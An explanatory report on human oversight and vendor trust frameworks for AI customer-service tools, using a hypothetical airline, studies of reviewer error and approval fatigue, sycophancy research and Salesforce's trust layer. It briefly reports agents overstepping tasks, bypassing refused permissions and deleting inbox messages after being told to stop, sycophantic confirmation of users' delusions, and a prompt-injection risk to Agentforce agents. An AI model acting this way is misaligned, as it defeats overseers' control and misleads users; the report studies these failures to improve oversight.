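A reviewer who notices an error may still let it pass if fixing it takes too long. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors that compared AI drafts with real replies. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than writing replies themselves. If an airline sets a target of 20 replies an hour, a reviewer has three minutes for each draft. Each draft that takes her nine minutes to rewrite puts her two drafts behind, which gives her a reason to approve the next one despite any errors.

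With agents, a refusal may not stop the action. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts a worse case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Instructing the model is therefore a weak way to control it. If the airline's assistant can issue refunds, the payment system itself should block any refund that lacks an employee's approval.

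### How many errors remain after review

The airline's staff review 10,000 drafted refund replies a month, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors, 160 wrong replies (1.6% of all replies) still reach customers. If haste and automation bias reduce the catch rate to 25%, 300 wrong replies (3%) reach customers. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a third of the errors, so 25% isn't far-fetched.

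Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, for instance by "correcting" a right deadline to one they remember from last year. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct and *w* the share of correct drafts that they spoil, then

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The table shows what happens if reviewers spoil one correct draft in a hundred.

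| Review | Wrong replies if reviewers spoil no correct drafts | Wrong replies if they spoil 1% of correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 (4.0%) | 400 (4.0%) |
| Careful, catches 60% | 160 (1.6%) | 256 (2.6%) |
| Hasty, catches 25% | 300 (3.0%) | 396 (4.0%) |

In the bottom right cell, review at three minutes a draft takes 500 hours a month and prevents four wrong replies, or 125 hours for each. Review does more harm than good once *w* exceeds ec/(1 − e), which is about 1% for the hasty reviewers and 2.5% for the careful ones. These thresholds are low because most drafts are already correct, so reviewers have many more chances to spoil a draft than to fix one.

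Few studies measure this second kind of mistake. Yan's experiment measured it in 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 5.9% of the necessary ones. This suggests that *w* could easily be more than 1%, although refusing an action isn't the same as spoiling a reply.

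The airline would do better to review fewer drafts more carefully. Perhaps half of the 400 errors are in 1,000 drafts that staff can identify beforehand, such as those about schedule changes or those that rely on a page overdue for review. Careful reviewers would correct 120 of these 200 errors and spoil eight correct drafts, leaving 288 wrong replies overall. At six minutes a draft, this takes 100 hours, while hasty review of every draft takes 500 hours and leaves 396 wrong replies.

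### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve a long series of mostly harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. An early Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

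Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though plans may also need more changes than commands do. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving as well as growing trust.

To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

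The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), where a human check would have been most useful, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If every command had needed approval from both, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), up from 89.0% for the classifier alone.

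Anthropic, which sells the product, published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so developers protecting their own projects may well be more careful. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

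Yan's participants did better than the testers, but they answered only 18 requests. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Nearly a third of these approvals were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the rate is 32%. Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked them about. People in every group felt highly in control, so an airline would learn little about how many errors its reviewers stop by asking them how much control they have.

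In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had switched to a mode that approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Users can still supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

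*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests remedies including adding small obstacles that make people look before approving, rotating people between tasks, monitoring for careless approvals, and removing incentives to approve by default. Rotating staff to unassisted work would also help them keep the skills they need to check drafts.

### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Human oversight improves accuracy only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to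 large effect, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments with the same interface and equally accurate AI illustrates the difference:

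| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The airline should therefore measure how often its reviewers answer refund questions correctly without seeing a draft. The drafts are right 96% of the time, so reviewers who are right less often may be the wrong people to check them.

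The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, select and analyse newer experiments, and its collection included 420 papers by October. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results bear on the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task, so dividing the work may be an alternative to having one check everything the other does. At the airline, the assistant could find the passage and draft the wording while an employee decides whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

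Other researchers attribute part of the disappointing average to the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The finding is tentative because few experiments varied the feedback directly, but it is easy to act on. For example, the airline could give reviewers a weekly list of the wrong drafts they approved.

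None of these averages measures everything a reviewer does. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still stop a rare, very serious mistake, or give an angry customer someone who can make an exception.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, they make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, give a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the employee who approved the decision. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have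 a chance to review and approve the plan.

Several legal scholars accept much of the diagnosis but see more use for human overseers. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), treats fallible overseers as a familiar problem, since democracies have long designed institutions on the assumption that officials will fail. Oversight of AI could likewise include checks on the overseers. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may have several jobs besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down. A policy should specify which of these jobs the person has, because each needs different skills and powers.

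These replies limit Green's conclusion but do not refute it. An employee whose job is to listen to customers may do it well even if she misses most wrong deadlines. But a vendor that cites human review as a reason to believe its product is accurate is claiming that reviewers correct errors, and Green's demand for evidence fully applies to that claim.

The airline could get that evidence by mixing 100 drafts with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and intercepting them before they reach customers. If reviewers correct 25 of them, they probably catch between 17% and 35% of such errors overall. Adding drafts known to be correct would show how many the reviewers make worse. With a catch rate that low, the airline would probably prevent more wrong replies by fixing its policy pages and search tool than by hiring more reviewers.

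## Empowerment of the people who use the product

Empowerment is the principle that a product should leave its users more capable and in control of their own decisions. Vendors use the word for at least four things, and a product can improve one while damaging another.

- *Output.* The user gets more done.
- *Skill.* The user becomes better at the work, with or without the product.
- *Judgement.* The user makes her own decisions, based on accurate information and her own values.
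- *Access.* People can use the service at all, whatever their language, disability or expertise.

Salesforce's empowerment guideline mostly concerns output and access. Its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) adds good hand-offs between AI and people. In its earlier article, Salesforce also promised to raise people's "skill sets". Its example was a customer whose service staff resolved issues faster and used the time saved to sell more. This is evidence that the staff produced more, but not that they became more skilled at resolving issues.

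Empowerment also differs from oversight. An employee at the airline may be free to edit or reject every refund reply the assistant drafts for her, which gives her oversight of the product. But if she accepts its drafts for a year without looking up the rules, she may lose the ability to write replies without it or to tell which drafts she should reject.

Each sense needs its own measure, and each measure has a gap.

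| Sense | Measure at the airline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Cases an employee resolves per hour | Whether the problem stays solved, and whether the employee learns anything |
| Skill | Score on practice cases with the assistant switched off | Whether the job still needs that skill |
| Judgement | How often people follow the assistant's advice when it is wrong | Choices with no right answer, such as voucher or cash |
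| Access | Success rate for each group of customers | People who never open the chat |

### Faster work in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of workers' output. A company introduced an AI assistant to its 5,172 customer-support agents in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The first draft appeared in April 2023 and the tool was early, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

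A later experiment also found uneven effects on agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its support agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions. These agents finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but there was no significant change in how often customers came back with the same issue within three days. For the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, customers gave lower ratings and came back more often. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer.

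A count of closed cases could therefore mislead the airline. Suppose an employee closes eight cases an hour with the assistant instead of seven, but the share of customers who return with the same problem rises from 10% to 22%. She used to solve 6.3 cases an hour for good and now solves 6.2.

Output per hour can also understate the benefit, because it leaves out work that people could not do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. Of what they described, 45% was familiar work done faster and 36.9% was work they previously could not do. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells such tools, but the gain in new kinds of work is plausible, and a count of finished tasks would not identify it.

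### Whether users learn anything

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but learn different amounts. Companies have plenty of data on the work but very little on what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap": usage records show people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that can detect new skills are small.

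In one such experiment from Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant saved no significant amount of time, and those who had it averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. (The gap reported in the paper, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI that writes it.

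The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted those who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
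| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. This is encouraging, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked good questions may have been keener to learn, and a group of two is weak evidence. The study also covers only about an hour of work, done for a flat fee under instructions to finish as fast as possible.

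Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite in customer support, where agents seemed to learn from the assistant and kept some of the benefit during outages. Both results may be right. A support agent who reads hundreds of good suggested replies over several months sees how better colleagues handle problems and can reuse their phrasing. A programmer may paste in a solution without reading it. The studies also tested different things, and an agent who works faster from memory may not understand why a rule exists.

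Education has more evidence, but it is not much more consistent. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. In one of the studies, 211 American undergraduates researched an unfamiliar technical topic with either generative AI or traditional resources. Those who used AI knew more about the topic straight afterwards and a week later, and the gains lasted better among those who had asked it for explanations than among those who had asked it to draft their essay. In another, 22 student programmers did better work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but the benefit was gone when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later.

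Most of the 32 newer studies took place in universities rather than schools, and none of the 52 establishes whether gains last long term. Walker and colleagues found that AI often made learning more enjoyable for students without increasing how much they learned. Users' reports in a vendor's survey that a product has "upskilled" them are therefore weak evidence that it has.

The airline could test its own staff by randomly giving half of its new employees the assistant from their first day and the other half after three months. Just before the second half get it, everyone would answer the same 40 refund cases without it. Someone would have to supervise the test, because in the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot after stricter warnings.

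### Flattery and the user's own judgement

Language models tend to agree with their users and praise them, even when a correction would be more useful. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. It can make someone more confident in a false belief, or more willing to leave a personal decision to the model.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Under their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill does not automatically count. Someone with GPS, for example, is no worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. By that standard, an airline employee loses little by forgetting the dimensions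 of a cabin bag, but if she forgets the refund rules, she can no longer check a draft.

The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. Another Claude model rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

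Flattering agreement was the most common way the assistant distorted users' beliefs, ahead of outright invention. In some conversations it answered "CONFIRMED" as users described elaborate plots against them. In others it declared a partner or colleague "toxic" after hearing one side, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A groundedness test would miss most of this, because no document can establish whether a user's colleague is toxic.

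Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for any company that trains or tunes a product on customer ratings. When an airline customer writes, "So you owe me €600, right?", she will probably prefer "Absolutely!" to the correct answer of €250, at least until she receives the smaller payment.

The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". People who regret following advice rarely go back to tell the chatbot, so the count of actual harm is probably too low. Moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or the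 people giving ratings had.

For the airline's assistant, the simplest measure is how often people follow wrong advice, which Shen and Tamkin call overreliance and which automation bias helps to cause. The airline can't plant wrong advice in real conversations, but it could do so with volunteers working through invented bookings. It also needs to measure how often they follow right advice, because somebody who ignores all advice would score 0% for overreliance. For a choice between a voucher and cash, staff could ask the volunteers beforehand whether they need the money soon or plan to fly again, then check whether their decisions after the chat match their answers.

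### An answer, but no way to reach a person

A customer asks an assistant about a refund for a ticket she bought with points. The policy pages do not cover her case, and the assistant gives her the general refund rule. When she explains the problem again, it repeats the rule with the same link. The chat offers no telephone number or button for reaching staff, so she closes the window. Many systems would record that conversation as resolved because she received an answer and stopped asking.

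An average can hide a whole group of such customers. Suppose 180,000 of the airline's monthly conversations are in English and 20,000 in Turkish, with these results.

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 92% | 70% |
| Unsolved cases that reach a member of staff | 80% | 20% |
| Customers left with neither | 2,880 (1.6%) | 4,800 (24%) |

The airline could truthfully report that 96% of its customers get a solution or reach a person. But nearly a quarter of Turkish speakers get neither. Although Turkish speakers start only a tenth of the conversations, they outnumber English speakers among the customers who get neither. To find these customers, staff would have to follow up on a sample of closed chats in each language and ask whether the problem was solved. This would still miss blind customers whose screen readers don't work with the chat window, because they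 never appear in the logs.

A deployer also cannot assume that AI narrows the gaps between users. It narrowed them among the support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. But in one study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, a general AI tool for teachers in Türkiye lowered test scores among the students of weaker teachers. Their review found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality in education.

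### Augmentation, replacement and Salesforce's support team

The same AI tool can augment staff or replace them, although vendors often promise that it will only augment them. If a tool helps each employee at an airline resolve 15% more cases, 87 people can do the work of 100. The airline then decides whether the other 13 serve more customers, move to different jobs or leave. Output per hour is the same whichever it chooses, because the measure covers only the staff still resolving cases.

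In early 2025, Salesforce put its AI agent, Agentforce, to work answering questions on its help site. That September, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that chief executive Marc Benioff had told a podcast he had reduced the support team "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". A year earlier, he had stressed that AI would augment workers rather than replace them, according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage*.

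Salesforce, however, told reporters that the number of support cases had fallen, so it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*. In a later article, Salesforce attributes the smaller team to attrition and redeployment, and its head of personnel says that AI agents "are not about replacing people". Agentforce now resolves 63% of questions, with customer satisfaction close to that of human agents. Hundreds of employees have moved to other work, including evaluating the AI's answers. Salesforce also says it gives employees time to train during working hours, and it profiles former support engineers who are happy in new sales and customer success roles.

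A former employee called Benioff's claim a lie and said Agentforce was "not ready for primetime". If that is true, AI can't be the real reason for the smaller team. Other critics pointed to Salesforce's rival ServiceNow, which kept its support headcount steady although AI agents dealt with 75% of queries. If the comparison is fair, the cut was a choice even if the technology works well. Several critics expected Salesforce to repeat the experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced 700 customer-service workers with AI and was hiring people again within a year. Salesforce also cites Klarna, as an example of what it is avoiding.

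Benioff's figures and the company's account can both be true. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, redeployment covers less than a quarter of the 4,000 jobs, and more than 3,000 people must have left the team in some other way. Neither of Salesforce's articles gives a number for resignations or dismissals. Both quote people who got new jobs or the managers who hired them, which is good evidence that redeployment can work for an experienced engineer but doesn't show what happened to the larger group.

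The evidence for Salesforce as a whole is mixed. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that Benioff credited AI with a 30% gain in productivity. In August 2026 the company announced 133 more job cuts, many of them in engineering, in its third round of the year. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, notes that the official filings do not mention AI and that the company still employs roughly 80,000 people, up from the 76,000 reported a year earlier. More redundancies followed in November, though IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager* (2026) could not give a total. Salesforce's phrase "reshaping, not reducing" fits the company's total headcount but not the support team's.

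A buyer who is told that a product augments staff could ask the vendor for figures from one team that uses it: how many people worked there before and after the product was introduced, how many moved to other roles, resigned or lost their jobs, and what those who moved now earn. The airline should keep the same record for its own call centre.

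## What vendors' trust frameworks promise and document

A vendor uses a trust framework to vouch for its own AI product. An airline choosing an assistant can expect the framework to have five parts: a list of principles, an account of internal reviews, technical controls, documents for customers, and a contract. The controls are the only part that changes what the product does, and the airline can enforce only the contract. Salesforce has published material on all five.

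### What an internal review produces

At Salesforce, the Office of Ethical and Humane Use reviews AI products before launch. A product team answers a set of questions, a scoring scheme identifies the riskier products, and reviewers list what could go wrong with each one. They file ethical problems as "bugs" in the system that engineers use for software faults. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can delay or block the launch. Salesforce also has an advisory council that includes outside academics and civil society groups, but it only makes recommendations.

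Two case studies in the company's 2025 impact report show the results. One concerns an agent that writes sales emails. Reviewers worried that it would send messages no manager had approved, so by default it holds emails long enough for managers to read them. The company admits in the report that oversight is still difficult, because each email is stored in the record of a single sales lead and managers have no overview. The other case study concerns a tool that summarises students' records for their advisers. Reviewers approved it with instructions for the model not to make assumptions based on demographics, and suggested further tests for bias.

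Both accounts describe risks openly, but neither gives a failure rate. The report mentions "validated scenarios" in which the sales agent stayed professional with abusive people, but the airline can't tell from this how many conversations were tested.

Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities in the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. These counts measure activity, not safety, because they don't show whether reviewers stopped any launches. Product teams "may retest" a system after an update, which is weak wording because an update can make a product worse. GPT-5.1, for example, scored far below GPT-5 on grounding.

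Salesforce has also described its reviews to the OECD, which collects reports from AI companies under a G7 initiative. Salesforce (2025) used almost the same sentences there as in its own impact report, so the description on the OECD's website is not an independent finding.

### One request through Salesforce's trust layer

Salesforce's main set of technical controls, the Einstein Trust Layer (more recently called the Agentforce Trust Layer), sits between the company's products and the language model. Suppose the airline uses Service Replies, a Salesforce feature that drafts answers for staff, and the customer whose flight moved by five hours asks for a refund. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* and *Follow the Response Journey* describe what happens before an employee sees the draft.

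1. *Retrieval.* Software fills the blanks in a prepared prompt with the customer's details and a relevant help article. It respects the employee's existing permissions, so the draft can't draw on records she has no right to open.
2. *Masking.* The trust layer looks for personal data and replaces each item with a placeholder, such as "NAME_1" for the customer's name.
3. *Prompt protection.* Extra instructions tell the model how to behave, for instance not to answer without supporting data. They reduce the chance that someone can manipulate it.
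4. *Generation without retention.* The prompt goes to a model provider such as OpenAI, which has agreed to keep neither the prompt nor the reply.
5. *Toxicity scoring.* A classifier checks the reply for violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm, and gives it an overall score from 0 to 1.
6. *Unmasking.* The trust layer puts the customer's real details back.
7. *Audit log.* The system records the prompt, the original reply, the scores and any feedback from the employee, each with the time.

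The employee can then send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

None of the seven steps compares the finished reply with the refund policy, so a polite reply that gives the wrong deadline would pass them all. Salesforce's customer overview, *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, says that toxicity detection scans text "for accuracy", but the developer documentation describes scores only for categories of toxic language.

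The toxicity check may also let a harmful reply through. According to Salesforce, it returns a flag and scores to the application that requested the text, and developers and customers decide what to do with them. Salesforce warns in the same documentation that "not detected" does not mean "not toxic", and that the classifier has more trouble with region-specific language.

The retention promise also covers only outside model providers. Salesforce itself keeps the log and does the abuse monitoring that OpenAI would normally do with stored prompts. In 2026 customers became worried about Salesforce's own use of their data. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes Salesforce's reply that the purposes include "predictive AI models and service improvements", that eligible customers can switch off this sharing, and that the agreement with outside model providers is unaffected.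 An airline that wants nobody to reuse its customers' conversations has to settle both what outside providers can do with them and what Salesforce can do.

### Which steps apply to an agent

The airline's assistant is an agent rather than a drafting tool because it answers customers directly, and the two kinds of product get different protection.

| Step | Drafts for staff | Agent that answers customers |
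|---|---|---|
| Retrieval under permissions | Yes | Yes, within access limits that the airline sets |
| Masking of personal data | Available as a setting | Off |
| Prompt protection | Yes, in prompts built with Salesforce's tools | Yes |
| No retention by outside model providers | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicity scoring of replies | On by default | On by default |
| Toxicity scoring of customers' messages | Optional | Optional |
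| Audit log | Needs setting up | Needs setting up |

Several of these entries depend on the airline's own configuration. Salesforce's *Set Up Einstein Generative AI and Agentforce* warns that the trust layer won't work correctly until Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, has been set up. The airline also has to turn on audit data collection, according to Salesforce's *Discover Insights from Einstein Generative AI Audit and Feedback Data*. In 2025, the optional check on customers' messages was still a beta feature that an administrator had to activate, according to destinationCRM's *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now*.

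Masking is the largest difference. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* says the company disables masking in Agentforce because it slows agents down and hides details they need. For example, an agent looking for accounts similar to a given one must know what the first account looks like. Many customers reported less accurate answers with masking on, but the article doesn't quantify the drop.

Suppose each of the airline's 200,000 monthly conversations contains three personal details, and masking catches 95% of them. Masking would then reduce the number of readable details reaching the model provider each month from 600,000 to 30,000. For any details that arrive unmasked, the airline depends on the provider's promise not to keep them, which it can't verify. Salesforce has also planned to let Agentforce use models hosted inside Salesforce's own systems, beginning with Anthropic's Claude, so that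 customer data need not leave those systems.

Other vendors do offer masking for agents. ServiceNow documents a privacy layer that masks sensitive data for its AI agents and other assistants. UiPath, which sells automation software, also supports masking for agents and claims that it does not degrade the model's performance. Vendors may disagree because the effect of masking depends on the task. An assistant can explain the refund rules without knowing the customer's name, but it may need her real details to work out which of two similar bookings is hers. The airline could check the effect on its own product by running the same 500 test conversations with masking on and off.

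Masking stays on when staff run a prompt from Salesforce's Prompt Builder tool but is off when an agent calls the same prompt, according to Atlan's *Agentforce Data Governance*, a software vendor's summary of Salesforce's help pages. The airline therefore could not rely on a privacy test in Prompt Builder to check its agent.

A buyer could easily miss this exception. Salesforce disclosed it in a footnote to its 2025 impact report and mentions it in its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ*. Yet Salesforce's training page on the response journey says that all its generative products go "through the same Trust Layer journey". Its *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer* lists masked data among what the log records for agents, and its *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* presents masking as one of the layer's safeguards. Härtfelder repeated the claim in *Salesforce*, an article for heise online, reporting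 that the layer removes personal data before passing data to outside models.

Outside security researchers have also examined agents that have these controls. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* explains that an outsider could submit text that manipulates an Agentforce agent into exposing data, and that Salesforce reduces this risk by removing untrusted links from what the agent displays.

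### Which documents the contract covers

Contradictions between documents cause less trouble if the airline knows which ones count under its contract. In a list updated in May, Salesforce (2026) separates documents that meet its main customer contract's definition of "Documentation" from "Informational Resources".

| Documentation under the contract | Informational only |
|---|---|
| Model cards for Salesforce's own models | Annual impact reports |
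| Help pages on the trust layer, testing and monitoring | Training course on trusted agents |
| Certificate for its AI management system | Benchmark of AI models for business tasks |
| Help pages on data use and opting out | Blog articles on responsible AI |

The five principles, the review counts and the case studies appear in impact reports, so they are informational, while the help page on the trust layer is part of the Documentation. An airline that chose Salesforce because a training course described masking would have a weak basis for a complaint. Its lawyers should check what Salesforce promises in the contract about the Documentation, and whether it may change a help page during the term.

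Other terms bind the customer. According to Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, its acceptable use rules require customers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. They also prohibit giving end users individualised medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews and approves it. The airline should ask whether "You are legally owed €250 for this delay" counts as individualised legal advice. If it does, the assistant would break the rules by answering one of the most common questions stranded passengers ask.

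### Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM

Microsoft's principles include accountability, but Salesforce's five do not. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* presents accountability and transparency as the foundation for four other principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. The company organises its work around the four functions of NIST's risk framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and uses a central process to check before release that staff have dealt with the risks. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how the company has also reworked its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard.

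Microsoft also brings in outside testers through a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents, announced in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Testers from that many places may notice failures that staff at headquarters would miss, especially in less common languages. The number of partners, like Salesforce's number of reviews, measures effort, so a buyer would learn more from a list of what the universities found and what Microsoft fixed.

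Google describes a four-phase process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarises the company's 2026 report as an account of layered oversight. The most distinctive part of the framework is its definition of responsibility, which covers both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives and solve social and scientific problems. This definition accounts for the harm that refusing to answer can do. However, it also allows a company to count a popular new feature as evidence of responsibility, so a buyer should ask for evidence of reduced risk separately from evidence of benefit.

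Amazon and IBM show the difference between a control and a document. The airline could test the approval controls on Amazon's agent platform within a day. IBM ranked first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the airline could expect good documents from it, but would still have to find out how well an IBM model answers questions about refunds.

### What Salesforce publishes under each principle

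A table for Salesforce shows how far each principle has come towards a measurement.

| Principle | Control offered | Number published | How Salesforce obtained it | Outside check | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Retrieval, source links, limits on topics | Agentforce resolves 63% of questions on the company's help site | Its own records | None named | Keep policy pages current and test answers against them |
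| Safety | Toxicity scores, prompt protection, red teaming | More than 240 customer-facing capabilities reviewed in a year | Its own count | None named for the count | Decide what follows a flag |
| Transparency | Required AI notice, model cards, audit log | None in the 2025 impact report | Not applicable | Not applicable | Show the notice and switch on the log |
| Empowerment | Hand-offs to staff, accessible design | About 100 people with disabilities took part in usability studies | Its own studies | None named | Provide staff for hand-offs and find customers who get no help |
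| Sustainability | Smaller models, energy data on model cards | 66% cut in emissions from its own operations and purchased energy | Company-wide accounts | EY, for selected environmental data | Measure emissions per conversation |

None of these numbers measures how often answers were wrong or harmful. A question counted as resolved may have received a wrong answer, and the number of people in a usability study does not show how many of them could use the product.

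The accounting firm EY is the only outside checker named in the table. It gave "limited assurance", which involves less testing than a full audit, on selected environmental and employee data. The same stakeholder report includes the reviews of AI products, but EY's assurance did not cover them. A buyer who saw EY's name in the report could easily assume that it did. Salesforce also holds a certificate for its AI management system, which the next section considers.

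### Who has to do what

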